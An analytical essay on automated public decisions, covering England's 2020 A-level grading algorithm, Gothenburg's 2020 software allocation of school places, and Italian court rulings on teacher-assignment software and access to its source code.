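P is the predicted share. C is the share of the school's students who reached that grade or higher in the past, normally over three years at A level. The rest of the formula adjusts C if this year's class looks stronger or weaker than earlier ones.

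To make that adjustment, the exam boards divided students nationally into ten bands by their average result in GCSEs, the exams taken at 16. They then calculated how often students in each band had reached each grade in the subject. In Ofqual's example, 78.6 per cent of students in the top band got an A or A* (the highest grade), against 6.7 per cent in the fifth band. They applied these percentages to this year's class to get q, the share of students expected to reach each grade based on GCSE results, and to the school's earlier classes to get p. The last term, r, is the proportion of students with usable GCSE records, this year or in the past, whichever is lower, so the adjustment has little effect when few students have records.

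Suppose 20 per cent of a school's past history students got an A or A*, compared with the 22 per cent expected from their GCSE results. For this year's students, the share expected from GCSE results is 25 per cent, and 80 per cent of them have GCSE records. The predicted share for this year is 20 + 0.8 × (25 − 22), which is 22.4 per cent.

In a class of 25, 22.4 per cent is 5.6 students. The model rounded this to six, so the top six students on the teacher's list provisionally got an A or A*. The seventh got a B at best. Her teacher might have predicted an A for her, but in a class of this size the prediction did not affect the result.

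A further step could change the grade of a student close to a boundary. The model gave every student an artificial mark on a scale with 100 marks per grade, where an A started at 500. If the predicted share for A* was 8 per cent, the sixth student in this class would have had about 503. The exam boards then moved the grade boundaries nationally until the national results in the subject matched a prediction. If the boundary for an A had risen to 510, the student would have dropped to a B.

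Exam boards use statistical predictions in normal years too, but 2020 was still unusual. In a normal year, the prediction helps to set grade boundaries for the whole country, senior examiners look at students' work before recommending those boundaries, and a student's mark comes from what she wrote. In 2020 there was no exam work to look at, and each school had its own prediction.

The effect is easiest to see among the lowest-ranked students in a class. Ofqual gives the example of an imaginary school with 35 students, where four of 89 earlier students had failed the subject. The model predicts that 96.9 per cent of this year's class will pass, so the student ranked last provisionally fails, even if her teacher had predicted a C. Nationally, teachers predicted a fail for 0.3 per cent of A-level entries (roughly 2,000), but 1.8 per cent (roughly 13,000) received one.

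Critics sometimes overstated the problem for the strongest students. In a press release republished in Statewatch's *UK* (2020), Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on the fair use of technology, claimed that a student on track for her school's first A would almost certainly miss it. Suppose a class of 25 resembles the school's earlier classes, except that a student from the top GCSE band has replaced one from the fifth. All the students have GCSE records, and nobody at the school has had an A or A* in three years. With the percentages in Ofqual's example, she raises the predicted share for an A or higher from zero to 2.9 per cent. If she is ranked first, she needs only 2 per cent, so she gets the A. But the predicted share for an A* is only 1.4 per cent, so she has almost no chance of that grade, although 36 per cent of students in her band achieve it nationally.

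### The exemption for small classes

A school's record is a poor guide when a class has only three students, because one unusual student changes the result by a third. Ofqual therefore gave more weight to teachers' predictions in small classes. It measured size by the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the total entry in earlier years, an average that stays fairly close to the smaller number:

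size = 1 ÷ (0.5/current entry + 0.5/past entry)

The weight given to teachers' grades depended on group size, calculated as the harmonic mean of the number of students in the 2020 class and the number over the previous three years. Students received their teachers' grades if the size was below 5, and those grades had no weight if it was above 15. Between these limits, the model blended the teachers' predictions with a statistical prediction. For example, a class of eight with 24 students over the previous three years had a size of 12, so the teachers' predictions counted for 30 per cent of the grade distribution and the statistical prediction for 70 per cent. Students also received their teachers' grades if their school had never taught the subject before, because there were no past results to use.

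Using teachers' grades for small classes was statistically reasonable, but those grades were generous on average, so students in small classes tended to do better. In German, about 70 per cent of schools had classes small enough for teachers' grades to stand, compared with 9 per cent in mathematics. Among students with GCSE records, the proportion getting an A or A* exceeded the national prediction by 19.7 percentage points in Latin, 15.8 in German and only 0.4 in mathematics.

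Small classes are also more common in private schools. *Challenge to Ofqual's exam algorithm* (2020), by Monckton Chambers, whose barristers acted against Ofqual, says the exemption boosted private school students' results. Ofqual's own figures partly support this. They show the percentage of A-level grades that were A or A*, and the last column gives the rise as a percentage of the 2019 figure.

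| Type of school or college | 2019 | 2020 | Change in points | Rise relative to 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 43.9 | 48.6 | +4.7 | 11% |
| Comprehensive | 19.8 | 21.8 | +2.0 | 10% |
| Academy | 23.6 | 25.3 | +1.7 | 7% |
| Selective state school | 36.0 | 37.2 | +1.2 | 3% |
| Sixth-form and further education college | 20.5 | 20.8 | +0.3 | 1% |

Private schools gained the most in percentage points, and that comparison angered people. But they started from a much higher level, and comprehensives gained almost as much in proportion to their 2019 results. The colleges did worst on both measures. They often teach large groups, so they would have benefited little from the exemption for small ones.

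Ofqual had foreseen that small classes would do well. It considered lowering everyone else's results to keep the national totals on target, but rejected the idea because students in large classes would then have received lower grades than the statistics justified. The decision protected those students from an absolute loss, but they were still at a disadvantage when competing with students from small classes for the same university places.

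### Four days in August

Students received their grades on Thursday 13 August. Of 718,276 A-level grades, 58.7 per cent matched the teacher's prediction, 2.2 per cent were higher and 39.1 per cent, or about 281,000, were lower. Most of the lowered grades fell by one step, but 3.5 per cent of all grades, about 25,000, fell by two or more.

The 40 per cent figure is a share of grades, though news reports often described it as a share of students. Since most students take three A levels, the proportion who had at least one grade lowered was probably higher. The figure also compares two predictions, and nobody knows how many of those students would have done better in an exam.

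Some individual results still looked absurd. Landmark Chambers' *A level results system* mentions a student called Michael, who received three Es after his teachers had predicted three Bs. Students protested, and some lost university places, job offers and scholarships, according to *Legal action over A-Level results fiasco* (2020), a statement by the campaign group Good Law Project, which was preparing to sue on students' behalf.

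The legal threats had started before results day. On 12 August, lawyers for Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an A-level student at a comprehensive school in west London, wrote to Ofqual with Foxglove's support. They sent a formal pre-action letter two days later, and the Good Law Project sent its own that weekend. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *A-level results 2020* (2020) reports at least three threatened judicial reviews, in which a court would have examined whether Ofqual had acted lawfully.

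Parfitt-Ford's lawyers argued that Ofqual had exceeded its statutory powers, discriminated unlawfully, followed a faulty procedure and broken data protection law. Cornerstone Barristers, another set of chambers on his side, put the fairness argument most clearly in *U-turn on A-level algorithm in wake of JR threats* (2020). The model profiled students mainly by their school's past performance and their position in the class, so it carried the school's historic disadvantage into their grades. The Good Law Project focused on the lack of an appeal.

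At four o'clock on Monday 17 August, less than 24 hours before Parfitt-Ford's lawyers planned to file their claim, Williamson announced that students would receive their teachers' grades, or keep the model's grade if it was higher. The change also covered GCSEs, whose results were due three days later. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, blamed a "mutant algorithm". *Teaching Resources for Embedding Ethics in Mathematics* (2023) uses the phrase as material for a student essay. But the model had followed Ofqual's published rules, and Johnson's government had given the instruction to keep results near their previous level.

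No judge ruled on the claims. The threat of litigation clearly put pressure on ministers, but so did the protests, and Scotland had dropped a similar system the week before. It is therefore hard to say how much the lawyers contributed.

### Whether software made the decision

Ofqual's view was that the exam boards did not use automated decision-making when they applied the model, and that teachers and exam board officers were involved in decisions on the grades. The data protection regulator reported this view in a statement quoted in Computer Weekly's *ICO acknowledges GDPR concerns over A-level results scandal*. If Ofqual was wrong, the grades needed one of the justifications in Article 22 of the GDPR.

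Ofqual had a better argument than its critics usually admitted, because its model preserved the rankings of teachers who knew the students. If the sixth-ranked student got an A and the seventh a B, that was partly because a teacher believed the sixth was stronger.

In the blog post *A-levels and data protection* (Information Rights and Wrongs, 2020), a data protection specialist called the regulator's statement "rather odd" and thought Ofqual's position conflicted with its own privacy assessment. The post accompanied an article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Potential data protection challenges to A level results*, which describes the standardisation as a decision reached by automated processing. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons was more cautious, and suggested that whether the grades counted as automated decisions could depend on how much teachers and exam boards had intervened, including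 on appeal.

Nobody decided that the seventh-ranked student's knowledge of history was worth a B. The teacher decided whether one student was stronger than another, but she didn't decide how many would get an A, and she couldn't change a result that seemed wrong to her. Seventh place could mean an A at one school and a D at another. The exam board officers ran the calculations and applied the national boundaries, but they had no work by the student to assess.

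The critics therefore seem to have been right about classes above the threshold of 15. Ranking a student takes judgement, unlike data entry, but it isn't review by someone with the authority to change her grade. Ofqual was right about the smallest classes, where the teacher's grade stood and the teacher had in effect decided. The classes in between are harder to classify. A student who took one subject in a tiny class and another in a large one could have received a results slip with one grade decided by a teacher and another by software, without being able to tell which was which.

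The data protection regulator told PrivSec Report after the withdrawal that its enquiries were continuing. No case went to court, so how Article 22 applied to the grades remained unresolved.

### The case for standardising grades

Without some correction, results would have risen far more than in any previous year. Teachers' predictions would have raised the share of A-level grades at A or A* from 25.2 to 37.7 per cent. The year before, that share had changed by about one percentage point.

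Teachers could predict grades honestly and still produce a total that was too high. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had generally predicted how students would perform on a good day. If ten students each have a 70 per cent chance of an A, then an A is the best guess for every one of them. A teacher would therefore predict ten As, but on average only seven of the students would get one in an exam.

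Ofqual's stronger argument was that some schools were more generous than others, so grade inflation would not treat the class of 2020 equally, as a general rise would have. In *Fairness in awarding* (2020), a blog post published a week before results day, the regulator warned that a student at a more optimistic school would gain an unfair advantage. A student whose cautious teacher predicted a B could lose a university place to an equally good student whose teacher predicted an A. The withdrawal did not help the student with the cautious teacher unless the model had given her a higher grade. It also allowed the inflation. Since everybody received the higher of the teacher's and the model's grades, at least 37.7 per cent of the final grades must have been an A or A*.

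Ofqual also defended the model's accuracy. When it tested the method on 2019 results, excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, more than 90 per cent of predictions were within one grade of the actual result in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. It considered the rate of exactly correct grades similar to the consistency of ordinary exam marking. Both claims assume that teachers rank their students correctly, which Ofqual couldn't check because teachers had submitted no rankings in 2019. Even an error of one grade can matter to a student who needs an A for university and gets a B.

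Ofqual also reported that 96.4 per cent of A-level grades were within one grade of the teacher's prediction. This includes the 35.6 per cent that the model had lowered by one grade, so the figure is unlikely to reassure those students. It also does not show that the grades were accurate, because Ofqual itself considered the predictions too high.

Ofqual and Cornerstone addressed different questions about discrimination. Ofqual compared the relationship between students' backgrounds and their grades in 2020 with that in 2018 and 2019, and found no evidence that the new process had introduced bias. Cornerstone complained that the model preserved the old disadvantage. Both can be true, because if students at a poor school had always received few top grades, a model that gave them few again would pass Ofqual's test. In a normal year, a student at that school can sit the exam and do better than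 the school's past results would predict.

The Royal Statistical Society asked for an independent review, partly because it believed the lack of openness about the models had distressed students and threatened public trust in statistics. The Office for Statistics Regulation (2020), which oversees official statistics in Britain, at first said that regulating public bodies' operational use of models wasn't part of its role. It later agreed to examine how all four UK nations had developed their models, and published *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* in March 2021.

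The regulator feared that the backlash would make public bodies less willing to use statistical models, and it wanted them to learn from 2020 instead. That aim is sensible, since human judgment without a model can also be unfair, as when some teachers grade more generously than others. But the review deliberately left out the effects on individual students and the policy question of how best to award grades without exams, which were the subjects of most of the anger in August. Better documentation and earlier outside criticism might have exposed the problems with small classes sooner, but the seventh student's grade would still have depended on how earlier students at her school had done.

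### Accuracy, individual treatment or appeal

It is unclear whether accuracy was what failed first, because nobody could check the grades against exams that hadn't taken place. The government did speak of "significant inconsistencies" in the results, according to a later decision by the ICO. Three Es for a student with three predicted Bs are a strong sign of error, and 25,000 large reductions probably contained many more errors. For the roughly 256,000 grades that fell by a single step, the model may often have been closer to the likely exam result than the teacher was.

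The lack of individual treatment came earlier and was easier to see, as it was part of the design Ofqual had settled on before the summer. Ofqual conceded in its blog post that a statistical model can never determine how an individual student might have performed. Foxglove's slogan, "Grade the student, not the school", appeared the day before results came out. Parfitt-Ford had the highest possible grade in six of his GCSEs and the second highest in five. The model used those results to raise the prediction for his whole class, but they had no separate effect on his own grade. Even a student ranked first in her class could get no higher grade than the school's record and the class's GCSE results allowed.

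Students accepted their teachers' grades afterwards, but this doesn't quite show that they wanted a person to judge them. The government gave each student the higher of their teacher's grade and the calculated one, so nobody lost by the change. If teachers had marked down 39 per cent of students and software could have raised their grades again, many students might have preferred the software.

The appeal arrangements did very little to make up for the missing individual treatment. Schools could appeal to the exam board if they suspected a mistake in applying the process. Students couldn't appeal directly, and no one could appeal on the grounds that the model had worked as intended but produced the wrong grade. Days before the results, the government promised appeals based on mock exams, the practice papers that schools set during the year. Parfitt-Ford pointed out that the pandemic had disrupted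 many of these exams. Ofqual published guidance on these appeals and then withdrew it.

Ofqual's *Letter to heads of centre* (2020) explained why students couldn't challenge their teachers' predictions or rankings. Anyone hearing such an appeal would have to be better placed than the teachers to judge the student's likely grade, and Ofqual believed no one was. This is a fairly convincing answer to a student who thinks her teacher ranked her too low, except in cases of bias. But most students who were angry in August agreed with their teachers and wanted to challenge the model. If teachers were the best judges, Ofqual's reasoning supported these students.

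The Good Law Project's lawyers proposed either allowing everyone whose grade had fallen to appeal on the merits or preventing any grade from falling by more than one. The limit would have been easy to apply and would have left most of the standardisation in place. It would have changed about 25,000 grades, including all three of Michael's, but would not have helped a student who needed an A and received a B.

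The appeal on the merits would have gone further, but it needed evidence about each student. Without exam papers, appeal panels would have had to rely on mock exams, coursework and teachers' opinions, which were the basis of the predictions Ofqual considered too generous. Accepting this evidence would have restored much of the inflation one student at a time, while rejecting it would have left students with an appeal they could rarely win. Scotland had planned an appeal of this kind, but its government still had to abandon the lowered grades before England published its grades.

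## School places allotted by software in Gothenburg

In spring 2020 Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, used software for the first time to allot about 12,000 school places. The program measured the distance from home to school in a straight line, although a large river divides the city, and hundreds of children got places on the opposite bank. An exam board can raise one student's grade without lowering anyone else's, but a school authority that moves a child into a full school has to add a place or move another child out, so one wrong placement can affect several families.

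The fullest account is Charlotta Kronblad's chapter in Vinge and Fjaestad's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), a book on AI in public administration. Kronblad is a former lawyer who now researches digital transformation at the University of Gothenburg. The software placed one of her sons, and she sued the city and lost. She also has a theory to defend. She is open about her involvement and remarks that losing may have been the best outcome for her research. The city's publications confirm that the allocation went badly wrong. Her account of the court case gives one side's view, though she quotes the key passage of the judgment.

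### A straight line across the river

Under the Swedish Education Act, a municipality should place children in the schools their parents choose, unless this would deprive another child of a place near home. Under case law, a city that ranks children by distance must measure it along the walking or cycling route. Gothenburg's software broke both the law and the city's own published rule. In the press release *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (May 2020), Göteborgs Stad promised a school within about two kilometres for the youngest pupils, four for years 4 to 6 and eight for years 7 to 9, all measured along the route to school.

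In earlier years administrators had placed children by hand, using spreadsheets. This time software allotted the places, and the city posted the results on its website at four in the afternoon on 30 April, just before a long weekend. Pupils from Kronblad's son's primary school had gone on to the same lower secondary school for over a decade. Now his classmates had places in eight schools, and four children from a single block had places in four different ones. About a hundred children from Majorna, a central district, were to attend school across the river at Lindholmen. They would have needed a tram, a bus and a boat to get there, although the two areas look close on a map.

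In an article for the Foundation for European Progressive Studies, FEPS (2025), Kronblad writes that the program optimised only straight-line distance. The city's auditors later made the milder finding that the system took too little account of parents' wishes. The city's preliminary figures show that 78 per cent of children got their first choice, down from 88 per cent the year before. These figures don't settle whether the program ignored parents' wishes entirely, because many parents choose the nearest school and would have been satisfied anyway.

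### Two pupils and two schools

Suppose a river separates two schools, North and South, and each has one place left. Elin lives on the south bank and wants to go to South. Omar lives on the north bank and wants to go to North. The only bridge is several kilometres away.

| Pupil and school | Straight line | On foot |
|---|---|---|
| Elin to North | 1.0 km | 7.0 km |
| Elin to South | 2.0 km | 2.3 km |
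| Omar to North | 1.2 km | 1.4 km |
| Omar to South | 1.5 km | 10.0 km |

If the city ranks the children by walking distance, both get the school they want, and neither walks more than 2.3 km. If it ranks them by straight-line distance, Elin comes first for North, so she gets its only place and has to walk 7 km. Omar has to take the place at South, 10 km away. A program that minimised the total straight-line distance would produce the same result, since 1.0 + 1.5 is less than 2.0 + 1.2.

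The software's distance from Omar's home to North is nearly right, and North is his nearest school by either measure. He loses his place because of the error in Elin's distance. In a real city, he might then take a place at South from a third child, who might take one from a fourth, and the last child displaced may live far from the river.

### How many children

The published counts seem to conflict. Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022), which announces a talk by Kronblad, says over 1,000 children were placed in the wrong schools, meaning schools that a lawfully coded system would not have assigned them. In the FEPS article, she writes that about 700 had to complete lower secondary school at the wrong school.

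The larger number covers the original allocation, which included several year groups, while the smaller one covers only pupils who spent years 7 to 9 in the wrong school. The difference will include younger children and children whom the city moved. By July the city had issued about 500 new placements to pupils who lived too far from their school or had another right to a new place, according to Göteborgs Stad's *Grundskoleförvaltningen är klar med ansökningar om skolbyten* (2020). Families could decline these placements, so fewer children may have moved.

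Both counts come from Kronblad and are best treated as estimates, but the city's figures suggest that she has the scale about right. The share of children who got none of the schools on their list rose from 4 to 13 per cent, even though parents could now list five schools instead of three. Among 12,000 children, that rise is about 1,000 children. They aren't necessarily the children who were wrongly placed, because a child can lawfully miss out on a popular school or be wrongly given a place at a school on her list.

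### Kronblad's lawsuit

In May 2020, Kronblad asked the Gothenburg Administrative Court to review the legality of the whole procedure, including the code, rather than appealing against her son's placement. If she had won, the city would have had to allot all the places again.

She argued that the city had fully automated the decisions, which Swedish municipalities could not lawfully do until July 2022. In 2020 they could use software only to support decisions that people made. She also argued that the system ignored parents' wishes and used straight-line distances, and that the resulting errors had spread across the city. She asked the city for the algorithm in about twenty emails. The city neither sent it nor issued a formal refusal that she could challenge. Her evidence was an analysis of the actual placements, from which she worked out what the program must have done.

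The city replied that its officials had made the decisions, using the software as a support tool, and had done their best to respect parents' wishes. It submitted no evidence for this and didn't need to, because the court held that Kronblad had to prove that the decisions were "made by computer software and not by municipal delegates". The court held that her analysis didn't prove this.

Kronblad concludes that she could not have won without the algorithm. That is true of her complaint about distances, but the code could not have shown whether an official had reviewed the results before the city published them. For that, she needed records of what officials had done in April, which only the city could have had.

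The administrative court of appeal declined to hear the case. Kronblad then turned to the Supreme Administrative Court, arguing that people cannot defend their rights against automated decisions without access to the algorithm and the data. She added that municipalities needed guidance, because the government was already preparing to let them automate.

While she waited, the city's auditors published their report. Göteborgs Stad's *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad* (2021) reports that they gave the committee of politicians responsible for schools the most serious grade of criticism but still recommended discharging it from liability. Kronblad's chapter in Vinge and Fjaestad describes the findings. The school authority had ignored warnings from headteachers and the software's developers about the straight-line distances, and had entered wrong addresses for some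 schools. It made only a few spot checks before sending out the decisions. The person who had formally made the decisions had not seen them, and nobody had referred placements that went against parents' wishes to a supervisor, although the authority's rules required it.

This last finding bears directly on the point on which Kronblad had lost, because an official who hasn't seen a decision can't have judged it, whatever the city told the court. Kronblad submitted the report as new evidence, but the Supreme Administrative Court refused leave to appeal without giving reasons, as it is entitled to do, and no court examined the algorithm.

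### Why individual appeals could not repair the allocation

By 20 May about 875 families had appealed. If Omar's parents had been among them, they would have known only their address, their choices and his result. They could have shown that North was his nearest school, but the city could have answered that another child lived closer. Anyone who checked his file would have found no error.

A right to an explanation wouldn't have helped much either. The explanation required by *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* concerns a person's own data, so Omar would learn that the program put him 1.2 km from North and gave the place to someone closer. This accurately describes what the program did, but the error is in Elin's data, which he has no right to see. Kronblad's group discovered the problem only because parents phoned each other and compared results.

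Even a family that proves the error can move its child only if a place is available. Elin and Omar could swap if both complained at the same time, but a chain of six children needs six willing families or a spare place somewhere. Gothenburg had few spare places. About 2,100 families applied to change schools before the autumn term, some for reasons unrelated to the allocation, and the city turned down 1,600 of them. It said many had applied to schools that were full. Some of those schools were presumably full of children whom the software had wrongly placed there.

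When the city corrected about 70 placements in year 4, it also checked children whose parents hadn't complained, so that everyone was treated equally. But it looked only for pupils who lived too far from a school they hadn't chosen. A 13-year-old who lost a school 500 metres away and got one seven kilometres away was still within the distance limit for her age. The city therefore corrected the worst results of the wrong rule but left the milder ones in place.

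To correct the rest, it would have had to run the allocation again with the right distances. The city was able to do this. In a reply to a government consultation, Göteborgs Stad reported five major re-runs of the admissions process in spring 2020 and countless smaller ones. But a new allocation would have taken places away from children who already had them, and in May the city had promised that no pupil would lose a place they wanted to keep. The promise was considerate towards children like Elin's new classmates at North, but it ruled out a full correction. The city could still have run the lawful allocation without putting it into effect, identified every child who had lost out, and given those children priority whenever a place became free.

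### How the authority and the courts left the algorithm unexamined

Kronblad, Anna Essén and Magnus Mähring (2024) explain the case through what they call organisational ignoring. *Justice blind to algorithms?*, a Stockholm School of Economics article about their research, describes this as a pattern in which public institutions prevent themselves and others from seeing an algorithm's faults. In Gothenburg it happened in three stages.

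First, the school authority avoided information by dismissing the developers' warning and sending out the results without looking through them. Then it withheld information. It never gave parents the algorithm, and it gave the responsible politicians an inadequate account of what had happened. Finally, the courts applied rules of evidence designed for decisions on paper and didn't ask to see the program. The three researchers distinguish the social injustice of the wrong placements from the legal injustice of having no way to correct them. Kronblad considers the legal injustice more serious, because any administration that tries out new technology will make some mistakes.

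The program used no machine learning, and anyone can understand why straight lines are a bad measure of distance in a city with a river. So it wasn't a black box in the usual sense, and Kronblad compares it to a white box wrapped in black paper. Publishing the simple code would therefore not have been enough if the authority had still declined to look at the results.

The theory fits the school authority better than it fits the courts. The authority went ahead despite a specific warning. The administrative court heard conflicting accounts from the claimant and the city, and applied the rule that the claimant must prove her case. That may have been a poor decision, but it isn't clear that the judges were avoiding anything. The Supreme Administrative Court gave no reasons for its refusal, so the refusal isn't evidence for or against the theory.

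### Ordinary administrative failure

Writing for the Adam Smith Institute, a British free-market think tank, Tim Worstall rejects the idea that the algorithm was to blame. In *This is a complaint about bureaucratic smokeblowing, not AI*, a reply to an article by Kronblad, he argues that foolish officials forgot the river and that the real scandal is an institution's refusal to admit and correct a mistake. He wants less bureaucracy and the kind of outside pressure to correct errors that markets provide.

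An outside review commissioned by the school authority found many failings that software had not caused. According to Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020), parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on individual caseworkers. Instructions changed while the work was under way, so the authority didn't treat all cases alike, and the lack of a case-handling system made it easier to change decisions without good grounds. No child in the reviewers' sample had gained a place through improper pressure. The authority's plan for the following year, Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020* (2020), consisted mostly of reorganisation, better capacity planning and rules that followed the Education Act more clearly.

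The next allocation went better. Göteborgs Stad's *Beslut om skolplacering i förskoleklass och grundskola* (2021) reports that 95 per cent of the children whose parents had listed schools got a place at one of them. The improvement doesn't show what went wrong in 2020, because the city had also worked to create more places.

A shortage of school places angers families even when the distances are right. ERR News' *Tallinn to assign school places based on walking distance from home* reports that Tallinn, the capital of Estonia, openly used straight-line distance for years and switched to walking distance in 2026. Parents still complained. Some children who lived beside a popular school didn't get in, and others faced a walk of more than 50 minutes, according to ERR's *Tallinna uus koolikoha määramise süsteem tekitab palju segadust*. If Gothenburg's software had used the right distances, the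 city would have avoided an unlawful allocation, but some families would still have been unhappy.

Worstall's argument, however, leaves out that the software let the authority issue 12,000 decisions without anybody reading them. A clerk with a spreadsheet could also have measured in straight lines, but a clerk who knew Gothenburg would probably have stopped at the first few children from Majorna on the list for Lindholmen. According to the auditors, the authority chose not to review the results, partly because it worried that administrators would be tempted to alter individual placements. That worry was reasonable given the pressure on caseworkers, but the authority could have let staff check the results for errors without letting them change individual placements.

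Worstall is right that people made the original mistake and then failed to correct it. His remedy is less convincing, because Kronblad went to court to have the error corrected from outside. A family without a school place can't easily switch to another provider, because the school authority owes the child a place under public law.

### Who should have to prove what

Kronblad proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that an authority using an algorithm must show that it did so lawfully. She also wants courts to be able to review the code itself rather than only individual decisions. She argues that Swedish law already allowed the court to request the program under its duty to investigate, or to shift the burden of proof, as Swedish courts sometimes do when only one side has access to the evidence. She cites a 2024 Supreme Administrative Court ruling in which a municipality had to account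 for the information behind a decision, though it came too late for her case.

Her proposal would remove an incentive to withhold evidence. Gothenburg won by disclosing nothing, and another authority in the same position would have good reason to do the same. The city could also have produced the evidence easily, since a description of the distance calculation and a record of who had reviewed which placements would have fitted on a few pages.

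The rule would need careful wording, though, because if the burden shifts only in "algorithmic cases", an authority can avoid it by denying that the case is algorithmic, as Gothenburg did. Once a claimant has given the court some reason to doubt that people made the decisions, the authority should therefore also have to prove that they did. Requiring a reason would stop claimants from forcing a city to defend its software on mere suspicion. Evidence that four neighbours were given places in four different schools ought to be enough.

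Shifting the burden of proof determines who loses when evidence is missing, but it doesn't produce that evidence. Courts can obtain it by ordering disclosure, as Italian courts have done in disputes over teacher placements. In Gothenburg, such an order would have had to cover the data as well as the code, because the incorrect school addresses might not appear in the code. The data include other children's home addresses, so the court would probably have needed an independent expert to examine them in confidence.

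Neither change would help much if the answer came too late. Kronblad sued in May, and the new school year began in August. By the time the auditors confirmed the errors the following March, the children had spent most of a year in their new schools, and moving them again would have harmed some of the pupils it was meant to help. A court that ordered the city to explain its distance calculation within two weeks could have exposed the error before the school year began.

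## Teachers transferred and rated by algorithm in Italy and Houston

The Swedish courts ruled on Gothenburg's school places without seeing the program. In Italy, software assigned teachers to jobs hundreds of kilometres from home. Administrative courts there ruled that teachers were entitled to the source code, and later faulted the education ministry because nobody could understand how the software had reached its results.

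Italy has no general statute on automated administrative decisions, so its judges worked out the conditions for them case by case. *La garanzia dello human in the loop alla prova della decisione amministrativa* (Marchetti, 2021) describes this as regulation after the event.

### What the ministry's software matched

Italy's 2015 school reform, known as the "Buona Scuola" (good school) law, let the education ministry hire teachers on permanent contracts through an extraordinary national plan. Candidates ranked all the country's provinces by preference. Those qualified to support pupils with disabilities also stated whether they preferred support posts or ordinary ones. The law required the ministry to go down each candidate's list of provinces and, within each province, to look first for their preferred type of post.

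*Automation and Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems in the Italian Public Administration* (Galetta and Pinotti, 2023) describes the software as an expert system built from if-then rules. It took in the legal rules, competition results and available posts, and automatically produced the rankings and assignments. The ministry used it to place new teachers and to process transfer requests from current teachers.

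The first leading case is the Consiglio di Stato's *Sent. 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019), a judgment of Italy's highest administrative court. In September 2015, upper-secondary teachers on the Bari ranking lists were offered permanent jobs at lower-secondary schools in distant provinces, in subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, colleagues ranked below them on the same lists got jobs in their home province, in the subject and type of school they had asked for.

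The hiring plan had two extraordinary phases, which may explain this. Phase B filled vacancies left over from ordinary recruitment, and phase C filled additional posts. Suppose Giulia is 50th on the list and Marco is 300th, and both want to teach history in Bari. In phase B, Bari has no history vacancy, so the software works down Giulia's preferences until it finds her a post in Milan. The vacancies run out before it reaches Marco. In phase C, new posts open in Bari, but Giulia already has a job, so Marco gets one of them. The software could therefore have followed its instructions correctly and still given a lower-ranked teacher the post that a higher-ranked one wanted.

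If this is what happened, the fault lay in the order of the phases, which people had chosen; otherwise, the program may have contained an error. The teachers couldn't tell whether to challenge the plan or the program. The court treated the two phases as a single procedure because candidates had made one application for both and all the contracts had the same legal starting date. It found that the results appeared to conflict with the statutory order of preferences.

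In August 2017 the court had already ordered the ministry to reconsider these teachers' cases without relying on the software, and to offer them suitable local posts according to their rank. A year later the regional school office changed their assignments, which the court took as indirect confirmation that the original results were wrong. That is fairly weak evidence, since a post that was free in Bari in 2018 may not have existed in 2015. The reversed ranking is much stronger, because it was visible in the ministry's own lists.

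The 2016 transfer procedure led to the second leading case, the Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019). Teachers hired in phase C complained that the software had moved them to distant provinces even though their preferred provinces had vacancies. The ministry replied that the algorithm was simply a mathematical version of its own instructions. But the ministry never showed which instruction had sent a particular teacher away from a province with a free post, which it should have been able to do if its claim were true.

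### Source code and trade secrets

The ministry first tried to answer questions about the software with a note to a trade union representing the teachers. According to Marongiu (2023), in *The Legal Qualification of Decision-Making Software in the Management of Employment Relationships*, the note set out the program's logical steps in ordinary Italian. In 2017, the regional administrative court for Lazio accepted that the average citizen could learn something from the note, but held that the union was entitled to the source code because only the code gave full knowledge of the program.

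The ruling was sensible because a note describes what the ministry wanted the program to do. If a programmer has made a mistake, the assignments will be wrong even though the note is correct. Primerano (2026), in *The transition towards a model of administrative decision based on algorithms*, reports that the Lazio court treated the code as an administrative act open to full access, even though a private company had written it in a language that neither the officials nor the teachers could read.

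Access to the code doesn't help much if the person who receives it can't program. Marongiu observes that the 2017 approach left those who asked for access to translate the code into plain language themselves. In 2019 the Consiglio di Stato moved part of that work to the authority, which must provide, along with the technical formula, an explanation of the underlying legal rule that citizens and judges can understand. Teachers need both the explanation, to know what the program should do, and the code, to check whether it does it.

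Suppliers often object that the code is a trade secret. This objection can block a challenge entirely, because a teacher who can't examine the method can't identify the mistake, and a court may then dismiss her complaint as unproven. In December 2019 the Consiglio di Stato rejected the objection for software that authorities use to exercise public power. It held that companies that supply such software accept the transparency this use requires.

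This is more generous to the teacher than the case-by-case balancing under data protection law. However, Marongiu explains that only people with a direct, concrete and current interest in the algorithm, such as a teacher it has transferred, can use the right of access to inspect it, and that copyright and trade secrecy still protect the supplier's code from everyone else, including competing software companies.

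As in Gothenburg, the code alone may not be enough to check a transfer, which also depends on the other candidates' data and that day's vacancies. In its April judgment, the Consiglio di Stato therefore required judges to examine how an authority built the program and how it entered, validated and managed the data. The judges must then ask whether the rule itself was logical and reasonable.

### Whether software may replace the official

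In 2018, the Lazio court had decided the case over the 2016 transfers in the teachers' favour. As the Consiglio di Stato summarises the ruling, the ministry had carried out no administrative activity and had left everything to an unknown algorithm. The Lazio court considered this incompatible with the principle that computers may only serve as instruments in an administrative procedure. On that view, publishing the code wouldn't have been enough, because an official still had to do the administrative work.

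The higher court upheld the result but replaced the reasoning. It dismissed the lower court's references to Orwell and called for a less emotional approach. It held that authorities should in principle be encouraged to let software produce the final decision in standardised procedures with many applications and objective criteria, because software is faster and excludes the negligence or bad faith of individual officials. In April the same court had even called the absence of human intervention in such sorting a proper expression of the constitutional duty of good administration.

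The ministry still lost, because it had assumed that whatever the software did was lawful. The Consiglio di Stato held that an authority must always prove that lawfulness and explain it in technical terms. This is the reverse of the burden of proof that defeated Kronblad in Gothenburg. The teachers didn't have to find the error, as the procedure was unlawful simply because it was impossible to understand how the software had assigned the posts.

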